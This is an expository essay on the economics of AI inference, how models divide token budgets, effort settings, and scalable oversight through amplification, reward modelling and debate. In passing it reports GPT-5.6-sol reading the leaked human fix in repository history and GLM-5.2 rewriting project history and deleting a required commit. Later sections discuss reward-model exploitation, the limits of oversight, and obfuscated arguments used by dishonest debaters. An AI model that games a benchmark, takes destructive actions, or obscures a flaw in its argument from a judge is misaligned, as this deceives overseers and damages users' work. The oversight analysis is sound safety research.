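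Other ways of measuring prices give much smaller declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year, while quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The quality-adjusted estimate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have been in training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated decline of 0.73 log points a year by 0.49.

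These results can be consistent because they apply to different buyers. Epoch AI's figure applies to someone who needs a fixed level of performance and always switches to the cheapest option that provides it. Someone who stays with the same model gets almost none of that saving. The 13-fold figure is also based on benchmark scores, and models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the figure is probably too optimistic for long, open-ended tasks.

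Even so, annual price declines can outweigh the exponential costs that Ord describes. If spending ten times as much adds 10 points, a 13-fold price cut adds about 11 on the same budget.

### Dividing compute between training and inference

A developer can also choose whether to improve performance by using more compute in training or at inference. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 units to run it for all its users. If ten times as much training would let the model give equally good answers with a tenth of the inference compute, the company could use 10 units for training and 10 for inference, cutting the total from 101 to 20.

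For the general case, let T be the compute used for training and I the total used for inference. Suppose that 1% more training compute allows c% less inference compute at the same performance. The extra training uses 0.01T and saves 0.01cI, so it pays as long as cI is larger than T. Total compute is therefore lowest when

T = cI

which means giving training a share c/(1 + c) of the total. If c = 1, the developer should split its compute equally. With c = 2 and a total of 300 units, it should use 200 for training and 100 for inference.

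In Hex, Jones measured a fifteenfold saving in inference from ten times more training, which makes c about 1.2 and means training should get about 54% of compute. If ten times more reinforcement learning saves only a factor of three in inference, as Ord estimated, c is about 0.5, and reinforcement learning should get about half as much compute as inference. Training should get more than ten times as much compute as inference, or less than a tenth as much, only if c is above 10 or below 0.1, and both are well outside the range of the evidence.

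OpenAI's early figures were roughly in line with an equal split of compute between training and inference. It was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year when leading models were trained on around 10 trillion, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one.

The argument assumes that the developer knows in advance how much people will use the model, and that more training can still reduce inference compute near the current split between the two. A developer that has already used every known training method that saves inference compute may have to spend far more on inference. Compute gets cheaper over time, which favours inference because most of it comes later. The calculation also holds usage fixed, although cheaper answers would probably attract more users.

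The same trade-off gives large developers an advantage. In a simple model from Epoch AI, output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute and T is training compute. If c = 1, doubling both quadruples output, because the developer can run twice as many copies and each better-trained copy produces twice as much from the same compute. A strong model with many users may therefore cost less per answer than its training bill suggests.

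### A run worth millions of dollars

Few tasks justify spending millions of dollars on inference, but OpenAI found one in September 2026. Its agents proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, each of which carries a $1 million prize. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a hundred years of work by a single agent.

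OpenAI put the compute cost in the millions of dollars, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026). The $1 million prize alone couldn't have justified this, even if success had been certain. For example, if the run cost $5 million and had a 10% chance of success, a proof would have to be worth more than $50 million. Scientific prestige and a demonstration of a new model might be worth that much to OpenAI, but to very few other buyers.

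Several things made the run a better bet than its size suggests. OpenAI used an unreleased model, and *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company describing a "step change" in the model's performance. A much weaker model might have had so little chance of success that even 10,000 agents would have failed. OpenAI had also heard rumours that two of the prize problems had just been solved, which suggested that others might be solvable too. And the proof checker Lean could verify the result almost without error, although Willison reports that writing the proof in a form it could check took another 17 hours.

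If the price trend continued, the same run might cost a thirteenth as much a year later. But by waiting, OpenAI would probably have lost the chance to publish first. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were already working on related problems, and Buckmaster says OpenAI started only after hearing about their work. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) announced one result from an effort that covered all the open prize problems and a few more, so the cost of this success should also include whatever OpenAI spent on the other problems.

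## Whether models spend computation where it pays

An agent working on a single task should stop once the benefit of the next computation no longer justifies the resources it would use. When several tasks share one budget, using a token on one task means giving up whatever it could have achieved on another. Current models mostly don't divide their computation on this basis, though training or an outside program can improve the division.

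### The rule for dividing a budget

Suppose task i is worth vᵢ, and an agent that spends bᵢ tokens on it solves it with probability qᵢ(bᵢ). The agent wants the largest total value, Σ vᵢqᵢ(bᵢ), from a fixed number of tokens. If another thousand tokens would add more value on one task than on another, the agent should move tokens to the first. At the best division no such move remains, so every task that gets tokens satisfies

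vᵢ qᵢ′(bᵢ) = λ

where qᵢ′ is the gain from one more token and λ is the same for all tasks. If even the first tokens on a task would add less than λ, the task gets none.

For example, an agent might have 12 attempts to divide in advance among four equally valuable bugs, with perfect tests to check the patches:

| Bug | Success rate per attempt | Equal division | Chance of a fix | Best division | Chance of a fix |
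|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 3 | nearly 100% | 1 | 95% |
| B | 50% | 3 | 87.5% | 4 | 93.8% |
| C | 10% | 3 | 27.1% | 7 | 52.2% |
| D | 0.1% | 3 | 0.3% | 0 | 0% |

The equal division fixes 2.15 bugs on average, and the best division fixes 2.41. The best division gives the easiest bug, A, one attempt and the nearly hopeless one, D, none. A second attempt at A would add 4.8 percentage points to the chance of fixing it, and a first attempt at D would add 0.1. The last attempts at B and C add 6.3 and 5.3 points, which is as close to equal as whole attempts allow. If fixing D were worth a hundred times as much as fixing any other bug, D should get seven of the twelve attempts.

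An agent can best divide its computation among tasks by always giving the next attempt to the task where it adds the most value. This works if each attempt at a task adds less than the previous one. A long chain of reasoning may add nothing until it is nearly finished, and in that case the agent has to choose which tasks to finish and which to skip. Ranking tasks by value per token is a good approximation, so a 10-point question that takes 2,000 tokens should come before a 15-point question that takes 10,000.

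### Exams with a shared token budget

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether models do anything like this. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. The models saw every question and its point value at the start, and could answer in any order, skip questions and come back to them. The researchers made 50 exams of each length and reused them with different question orders and point values to measure the effects of order and point value separately.

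Five of the models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. To estimate the effort spent on each question, the researchers split each model's reasoning wherever it mentioned a question number. They counted a question as seriously attempted if the model spent at least 200 tokens on it or worked on it in at least two separate passages.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
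|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of effort with position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Correlation of effort with difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Correlation of effort with point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Questions seriously attempted, five smaller models | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Score compared with equal separate budgets, in points | +2.6 | −0.4 | −5.0 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. A model that does this and runs out of tokens will neglect the last questions, so the correlation with position doesn't necessarily mean that models prefer early questions. But the models adapted little when the exam got longer. On 20-question exams, DeepSeek-V4 Flash seriously attempted only 23% of the questions.

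Models used more tokens on harder questions, but this tendency was weaker on longer exams. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't plan to use more tokens on hard questions and simply keep going once they are working on one.

The models also didn't choose the questions that offered the most points per token. To identify these, the researchers gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens for each. They divided the question's points by the tokens the model used, and assigned zero if the answer was wrong. On ten-question exams with random point values, the questions that a model worked on overlapped by 59% with the best set of the same size, which is what chance would produce. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. Nearly a third of the tokens went to questions that the model had failed even when it had 40,960 tokens for each one.

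Answering questions in the order given can lower a model's score. When the easy questions were worth the most points, putting the hard ones first lowered the average scores of the two DeepSeek-V4 models by 16 to 19 points. The smaller models' scores fell little, and some of these models answered out of order more often.

Telling the models to plan how to divide their tokens helped them reach more questions. On 20-question exams, the share of questions that the smaller models seriously attempted rose from 40% to 54%. But the correlation between effort and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08 for these models, so they were spreading their tokens more evenly without favouring the questions worth more points.

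With 20 questions, all seven models would have scored higher if each question had been asked separately with a twentieth of the budget. Some of this gap may come from questions interfering with each other in one long context, which separate prompts prevent. The models also had no running count of the tokens they had used, and had to guess how many each question would take. These difficulties don't explain why they ignored the point values, which were written in the prompt.

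### Plans made in advance

A model might do better if it planned before it started solving anything. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested this on 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each model first answered every problem once, and the researchers recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. The model then saw a pool of about 30 problems, with a budget of half the tokens it had used on all of them. It had to write a plan listing which problems to attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. The researchers scored the plan against the recorded results, using

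efficiency = (V − V_random) / (V_best − V_random)

where V is the number of problems the plan solves, V_random is the average for a random order, and V_best is the most that any plan could solve. If a random order solves 10 problems and the best plan solves 20, a plan that solves 11 has an efficiency of 0.10.

This was the actual average across four sets of problems when the token allocations were only advisory, so each problem used as many tokens as it had needed before. When the allocations were binding, the average fell to −0.60, equivalent to solving 4 problems in this example.

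Under the binding rule, a problem that gets one token too few counts as a failure and still uses up its whole allocation. This rule doesn't apply to the random order used for comparison, so part of the drop comes from the scoring. But the models also allocated tokens badly. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept each model's choice and order of problems but divided the budget equally among them. This recovered 57% of the lost efficiency, so the models' own estimates were worse than no estimates. Giving each problem its recorded token use plus 20% recovered 89%.

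Models' inability to recognise hopeless problems explains only part of this. Even in pools containing only problems the model had already solved once, efficiency under the binding rule was negative in 66 of 71 cases. Extended reasoning usually made models more accurate but did not consistently improve their plans. It did help them leave out unanswerable questions, raising the average share omitted from 26% to 47%.

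### Higher effort, worse results

Users have to choose an effort setting before they know how hard the task is. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at several effort levels on mathematics problems, science questions, command-line tasks and software bugs. Higher effort usually raised the average score, but the models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, where it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved at high.

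Extra work can do damage as well as waste tokens. On a task to clean up a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort but failed at maximum effort. It did more checking at maximum effort, but it also rewrote the project's history and removed a commit that the final tests required.

Many of the losses may still be due to chance. Each model tried each command-line task and software bug only once per effort level. If a model solves a task half the time at both levels, a quarter of such comparisons will show it succeeding at lower effort and failing at higher effort. In other data with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found losses about as often as chance would produce them. The results are therefore weak evidence that higher effort makes models worse at particular tasks, though a user who chooses it can't count on the model solving every task it solved at lower effort.

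The evidence of waste is much stronger. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol, the average cost of fixing a software bug that it solved at every level rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it made twice as many model calls and reread a growing history each time. Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money either. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as it did at low effort, and made 21.5 calls on average rather than 5.4.

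Some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from looking up the answer. The standard version of SWE-Bench Pro, the software benchmark, can leave the human developers' fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6-sol read this fix on 16% of the bugs at low effort and 75% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its xhigh score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, the same as its score at low effort. This comparison used only 44 bugs, and some other models still gained from effort, including Kimi K3, which rose from 54.5% to 70.5%.

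Whether more effort helps depends on the model and the task. On the physics questions with images in *CaveBench* (2026), high effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. The drop may occur because a model that examines an image for longer notices more details, misreads some of them, and reasons from the mistakes.

Delay can also hurt performance. *LOLPlay* (2026) tests models on the video game League of Legends. OpenAI's Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort and 6 at high effort, while its response time more than doubled. The three-task difference could be chance, but slower responses are a disadvantage in a real-time game.

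Low effort sometimes uses more tokens per solved task than higher effort. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of how agents search for and use tools, higher effort helped both models tested. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 5 used more output tokens per solved task at low effort (13,274) than at medium (9,741), because the total includes tokens used on failed tasks.

### Extra reasoning in stock trading

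A model that picks stocks can't test its conclusions the way it can test a program, because the result shows up in prices only later and with a lot of noise. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three inexpensive models score 100 American stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024. They simulated buying the ten highest-scoring stocks, betting against the ten lowest, and holding each position for five days. The models worked from numerical market data, from news articles, or from the same kind of articles with company names and other identifying details removed. Chen and Wang compared returns after trading costs at low reasoning effort with those at no reasoning, or at minimal reasoning for Gemini, which can't fully switch it off.

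None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain, but they were too imprecise to rule one out. The narrowest 95% confidence interval ran from −4.3 to +4.4 basis points per day, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. Over a year, that ranges from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 11, and a trader would care about much smaller effects.

Chen and Wang ran the models three times on 48 of the dates. With identifying details removed from the news, low reasoning reduced DeepSeek's returns on those dates by 9.0 basis points per day (95% interval 1.8 to 16.2), and the reduction appeared in all three runs. But over the whole year, the same comparison showed a small, uncertain gain of 1.4 basis points per day. Repeating the runs averages out randomness in the model's answers but doesn't add market days, so the harm may be specific to those 48 dates.

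The models also differed greatly in how much they reasoned. Based on the total token counts, GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort wrote only about 90 reasoning tokens per task to score 25 stocks, so the experiment hardly tested extended reasoning for Luna. DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 reasoning tokens per task across its three reasoning levels. Its returns didn't rise steadily with effort, and at maximum effort they were not reliably better than with no reasoning.

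A lack of benefit would be unsurprising if the inputs contained little information about future prices. Thirteen of the eighteen portfolios at the two lowest effort levels lost money on average.

*Quant-Arena* (2026) reports similar results for agents that design trading strategies. The highest effort level was best for three of nine models. Each model had about four effort levels, so the highest would be best for about two of the nine if effort made no difference, and the result is not good evidence of overthinking.

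### Retrying only after a failure

The simplest way to impose a better allocation is to start with low effort and move to the highest level only if an outside check rejects the result. Sun and colleagues used their recorded runs to calculate what this policy would have achieved. For every model and benchmark, it succeeded at least as often as always using the highest effort. The median saving was 25% on mathematics, 42% on science questions and 16% on software bugs. On the command-line tasks, four of the eight models cost more under this policy, though all eight solved more tasks.

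The policy has an advantage in this comparison because it gets a second attempt. Data from DeepSWE, the set of longer coding tasks, allow a fairer test in which every strategy gets two. GPT-5.6-sol solved 59.6% of the tasks with two low-effort attempts, at an average of $1.69 per task. A low-effort attempt followed by an xhigh one solved 76.8% for $3.80, and two xhigh attempts solved 79.9% for $6.04. Starting with low effort therefore achieved most of the gain from two xhigh attempts and cost 37% less.

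This policy needs a reliable check, which many real tasks lack. Without one, the model would have to judge in advance how much effort a task needs. When Sun and colleagues asked models to choose their own effort level from the task description, the results were not consistently better than random allocation.

### Predicting where extra compute will help

A small trained predictor can do better. In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) trained one to estimate how much each further attempt at a question would improve the answer. In some versions, the predictor uses only the language model's internal state after it has read the question and before it writes anything. An allocation program then assigns attempts one at a time, each to the question with the largest predicted gain, as in the example with four bugs.

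This achieved the same success rate as dividing compute equally, while using up to 50% less compute in mathematics and programming and up to 10% less in ordinary conversations. The predictor could work from the model's internal state, so models seem to represent some information about difficulty that they don't use in their own planning. The figures for mathematics and programming assume a checker that always recognises a correct answer, so the reduction would probably be smaller with an imperfect one.

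Small prediction errors can undo the benefit of allocating attempts by predicted success. In the experiment, half of the programming problems were impossible for the model. If the predictor gives an impossible problem a 1% chance of success, another attempt appears to add one percentage point, and later attempts appear to add almost as much. On a problem with a true success rate of 50%, the seventh attempt adds only 0.8 points. With a large budget, the program therefore gave many attempts to impossible problems and did worse than an equal division. Grouping problems with similar predictions and giving each group a fixed allowance solved this, because impossible problems then shared a group with very hard ones.

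In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) start from λ, the penalty per answer in the allocation rule. For each training question, they measure the accuracy of a majority vote over 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers, then choose the number that maximises accuracy minus λ times the number of answers. Raising λ never increases the total number of answers, so a simple search finds the λ that fits the budget. A small classifier then learns to predict these choices from features that take little compute to extract, such as the question's length and the numbers in it. On competition mathematics, the method generates one answer each for the easiest and the intractable questions and uses most of the budget on those in between.

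The largest reported gain was from 49.1% to 55.4% accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B, a relative gain of 12.8%. But the learned method used an average of 2.58 answers per question, while the equal division it was compared with used 2. Voting over two answers is also no better than giving one, since two different answers tie. A random division that used 2.98 answers on average reached 51.5%, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about 4 percentage points. The experiments used only 200 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, and the method requires measuring accuracy at every budget level before training the classifier.

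### Training the model itself

Allocation can also become part of how the model reasons. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a training reward. For a question x with correct answer y, a chain of reasoning z earns

log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Reasoning that raises this probability from 20% to 80% gains log 4, or about 1.39, before the penalty for its length. Because γ is the same for every question, it acts like the common price λ. In principle, the model learns to stop on each question when further tokens no longer earn that price.

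In each of five training rounds, the model writes four chains of reasoning per question. The researchers discard the chains that score below the average for that question and fine-tune the original model on the rest. They compared this with STaR, an earlier method that trains on any reasoning that leads to a correct answer. On science, common-sense, arithmetic and logic questions, their models used 23% to 32% fewer tokens than models trained with STaR, with similar or slightly higher accuracy. Their models also adapted better to difficulty, as the length of their reasoning differed more between questions they could answer without reasoning and questions they couldn't.

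These were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, whose chains of reasoning were only a few hundred tokens long. The training also used known correct answers. Unlike in the formal theory, the reward scores a complete chain, so it doesn't directly measure whether the next step is worth taking.

*Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) trained a model to begin each response by choosing NoThink, Short or Long mode. A correct answer in Long mode earns a reward of 1.0, whatever its length. In NoThink and Short the reward starts higher, at 1.3 and 1.2, but falls as the response gets longer. NoThink gives the highest reward for correct responses of up to about 800 tokens, Short for those up to about 3,000, and Long beyond that. NoThink and Short also have token limits, and an answer that comes after the limit counts as wrong, which discourages the model from choosing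 either mode for a hard problem.

The trained model, with 1.5 billion parameters, used 41% fewer tokens than the original on a set of competition mathematics problems, while its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. It used 76% fewer on easier, grade-school problems. The main difficulty in training was that the model chose a mode with a slight advantage more often, got more practice with it, and soon stopped using the others. Kassenaar and colleagues countered this by adjusting the training signal in favour of underused modes. An earlier two-mode version still collapsed to a single mode on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The puzzles were all about equally hard, so there was no benefit in reasoning longer on some than on others.

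## What oversight by an amplified weaker model requires

To train a model on a task, a developer needs a way to judge how well the model does it. A program can judge a chess game or a formal proof, and a person can judge a short summary. But a person can't easily judge a plan for a city's transport system, and its results may take ten years to appear. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for such tasks: iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate. Each uses extra computation to help an overseer (the person or model that judges the work) that is too weak to judge it alone.

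### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a human expert and a model that answers at random. The expert splits a question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the model, and combines the answers. The model is then trained to predict the combined answer. At first the copies are useless, so the model learns to answer only the questions the expert can answer alone. The expert can then use the model's answers to these questions to answer slightly harder ones, and the model learns those too.

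For example, an expert comparing two designs for a transit system might ask which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong. The expert could then break the question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city.

The extra computation consists of several calls to the model for each question. Together, these calls are supposed to produce a better answer than the model would give by itself, and the model is then trained on that answer. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. If each question splits into five and the cycle of answering and training repeats ten times, the final model approximates a tree of 5¹⁰ (nearly 10 million) calls, although nobody runs the whole tree.

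AlphaZero trains in almost the same way, with tree search as the amplifying step, but it can also use the result of each game as a standard. The only standard here is how the expert splits questions and combines answers, so the method works only if a person can coordinate copies of a model to do better than a single copy.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks, with a simple program in place of the expert. In one task, a rule sent each of 64 items to another, and the model had to work out where an item would end up after up to 63 steps. The program split a question about 32 steps into two questions about 16. On all five tasks, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question. Producing an answer took several calls to the model, but the extra computation was limited because the model trained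 on each answer about ten times. It also needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The tests did not show whether people can split up messy, real questions.

### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) use the extra computation to judge work instead of producing it. In ordinary reward modelling, a reward model learns from a user's feedback how to score work, and another model trains to get high scores. In the recursive version, the user first trains an assistant this way on a simple task. That assistant helps the user judge the work of a second, more capable model, which then helps the user judge a third, and so on.

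If the task is to write a fantasy novel, for example, the user would have to read every draft. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how each character develops. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, but together they must cover everything that matters, because the model writing the novel may do anything with an aspect that nobody judges.

The proposal assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, since a bare "yes" contains nothing to examine. If the answer must include an explanation, judging it is usually easier than producing it.

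Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors build up from one model to the next. Suppose each round adds 1 percentage point of new error. If half of the previous round's error also carries over, the total never exceeds 2%. If 1.5 times the previous error carries over, the total reaches 13% after five rounds and keeps growing. They suggest limiting how much error carries over by using several assistants at once or training some of them to look for mistakes.

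### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true, useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The models learn by playing against each other, as AlphaZero does.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) applies debate to a model that writes a large change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second objects to one step, a call to a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can then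 settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

The debaters do all the extra computation here, which is supposed to pick out the few statements the judge needs from a huge tree of possible arguments. Suppose a debater says how many prime numbers there are below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). She must also give the count for the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong, and her opponent picks a wrong one for the next round. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

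Irving and colleagues prove that in an idealised debate, a judge with a modest amount of time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debate, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers have short proofs. But the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

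Irving and colleagues base their whole debate proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they treat whether this is true as a question for experiments.

### Five conditions on the overseer

All three proposals assume that an overseer with enough computation can judge work it could not have produced. The overseer in the original papers is human, but the same reasoning applies to a weaker model that the developer already trusts. The assumption then depends on five conditions that the developer can test.

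The model must have some chance of success on every subproblem. If a verdict depends on 20 subproblems and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. A majority vote over three independent answers to each subproblem raises this to 86%, for three times the compute. But if there is even one subproblem the model can never solve, neither voting nor retrying will help.

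The amplified weaker model must also be reliable at checking the stronger model's work. A better model's mistakes tend to be harder to spot, so the checker's error rate on a weak model's work may underestimate its error rate on the stronger model's.

The overseer's errors must not coincide with the stronger model's. Suppose the stronger model is wrong 10% of the time and each check by the overseer misses a random tenth of the wrong answers. One check leaves 1% of all answers wrong but approved, and a second independent check leaves 0.1%. If half the wrong answers come from misconceptions that both models share, at least 5% of all answers will be wrong but approved, however long the overseer checks.

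Training can make this worse by steering the stronger model towards whatever the overseer misses. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example in which an agent was trained to play an Atari game using a fixed reward model. The reward model's scores kept rising while the real game score collapsed. They recommend collecting new feedback throughout training to correct such loopholes in the reward model.

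The overseer's performance must also not level off before it is good enough for the task. Jones's Hex programs levelled off well short of perfect play when given more search but no more training. Ord notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that gains from inference often stop after a few orders of magnitude, though AI companies keep finding ways to go further. A developer can test for this by planting known faults in the stronger model's work, raising the overseer's search budget, and checking whether the share of faults it finds stops rising before it is high enough.

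Finally, the developer must be able to afford the computation.

### The price of a hundredfold gap

In Hex and in the GPQA Diamond results, a model needed 14 to 15 times more inference to match one trained with ten times the compute. If the same rate holds for a second factor of ten, matching a model trained with 100 times the compute would take roughly 200 times more inference (14² to 15²).

Suppose an answer from the stronger model costs $1. The GPQA Diamond figure counts tokens, and the smaller model's tokens take less compute. Ord's earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), explains that developers usually increase a model's size and its training data by the same factor. A hundred times more training compute therefore means a model about ten times larger, with tokens that take about ten times as much compute. Judging an answer may also take less work than producing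 it, and the overseer may not need to judge every answer. For illustration, suppose that judging takes a tenth of the work and that the overseer checks one answer in twenty:

| Adjustment, added to those above it | Price of oversight per $1 answer |
|---|---|
| None: 196 times as many tokens at the same price | $196 |
| Each token takes a tenth of the compute | $19.60 |
| Judging takes a tenth of the work of solving | $1.96 |
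| The overseer checks one answer in twenty | $0.10 |

Oversight could therefore add about 10% to the developer's bill or multiply it by almost 200, depending on assumptions that nobody has checked against measurements of real oversight.

The exchange rate between inference and training is the most uncertain part of the estimate. The Hex figure already counts compute instead of tokens, so the first discount doesn't apply, and the final price is $1.13 per answer. Ord's essay gives a wider range for language models: ten times more inference is worth about 3 to 10 times more training. Closing a hundredfold training gap would then take 100 to 10,000 times more inference, and the price after all the discounts would be between 5 cents and $5 per answer. A hundredfold gap spans two factors of ten, so an error in the rate for one factor is squared, and the rate may not hold that far.

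Judging answers may not take less compute than producing them, because for some tasks judging is as hard as solving. Checking only a sample of answers also reduces protection. If the overseer checks one answer in twenty and recognises 80% of the bad ones it sees, it has only a 4% chance of catching any particular bad answer, but a 98% chance of catching at least one of 100 bad answers. Sampling therefore works well for faults that recur, but it would probably miss a single disastrous action.

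Irving and colleagues suggest that people judge only a sample of the debates, which can be enough to train a reward model to predict their verdicts on the rest. This saves the judges' time but adds the reward model's errors.

Whether oversight is affordable depends on the developer's alternatives. Leike and colleagues want safe training methods to cost no more and work no worse than others, because otherwise developers have a reason to choose less safe ones. A company might pay $20 to check a $1 answer before changing the software that runs a power grid, but it wouldn't do so for every email.

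### Does the stronger model keep its lead?

Some people hope that inference scaling will solve the problem of weak overseers. A developer could give a thoroughly tested model enough inference compute to match its untested successor, which would provide a trusted overseer about as capable as the new model. The developer could also run the older model on a very large compute budget before training the new one, to preview what the new one might be able to do.

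The main objection is that the stronger model can use extra compute too. Ord expects the most capable models to remain those with a lot of training compute, since they also benefit from inference. The rule of thumb in his essay shows how this works:

ability = log₁₀(training compute) + 0.7 × log₁₀(inference compute)

A hundredfold gap in training compute equals 2 on this scale. To close it, the overseer needs 2/0.7, or about 2.9, orders of magnitude more inference than the stronger model, which is roughly 720 times as much. If both models get ten times more inference, both gain 0.7 and the gap stays the same, so whenever the developer raises the stronger model's budget, it has to raise the overseer's by the same factor. AISI's results with long runs suggest that even this estimate may be too optimistic, since newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones.

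But the overseer may not need to match the stronger model's ability in order to judge its work. If judging takes a tenth of the inference that solving does, this is worth 0.7 on the same scale. An overseer with a fifth of the stronger model's training compute could then keep up with an equal inference budget of any size. An overseer with a hundredth of the training compute would still need about 72 times as much inference as the stronger model. So the objection is strong when the training gap is large or judging is nearly as hard as solving, but much weaker if the overseer is only slightly behind.

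Amplification could also widen the gap, because companies can use it to build the stronger model. Ord describes a process in which a company lets a model reason at great length, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the reasoning, and repeats. AlphaGo Zero was trained this way to play Go. After 40 days its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The rating without search was about the level of a professional. If the same loop worked for language models, their abilities could rise quickly inside a company before anyone outside knew. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires oversight of such a model only once the company puts it on the European market.

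Ord cautions that the loop might level off after a few rounds, take too long or need ever larger models. As of October 2025, he had not seen any company succeed with it for language models. DeepSeek's failed attempt with tree search is another reason for doubt, but the argument doesn't depend on tree search, since any reliable way of using inference to get better answers can also produce training data. Ord therefore recommends that companies disclose what their unreleased models can do.

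Supporters of decomposition and debate answer the objection differently. They don't expect the overseer to match the stronger model. A novice at Go can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but if two strong players continue the game from there, the novice can count the score at the end. In a debate, the critic can be a copy of the strong model, so it gets better whenever the strong model does. The judge only has to understand the last few statements. The overseer's raw ability would then matter much less. This works only if the honest side can find the flaw in a bad argument, and in some debates neither side can.

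### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The researchers improved the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to cheat. For instance, they stopped debaters from being evasive by requiring them to break their arguments into explicit claims. But they found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments.

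In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. The argument is very long and only a few of its steps are false, so almost every step the judge examines is correct. The honest debater can say only that it must contain a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two cases apart.

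Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number whose factors are unknown. A quick test proves that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. They don't think this argument would fool a judge, because the test for primality is much simpler than factoring. In physics, the honest and dishonest arguments looked more alike.

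They also explain how to build such an argument. The dishonest debater chooses a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then does the same with many other claims. If the answer is wrong, the argument soon contains several false claims that look reasonable.

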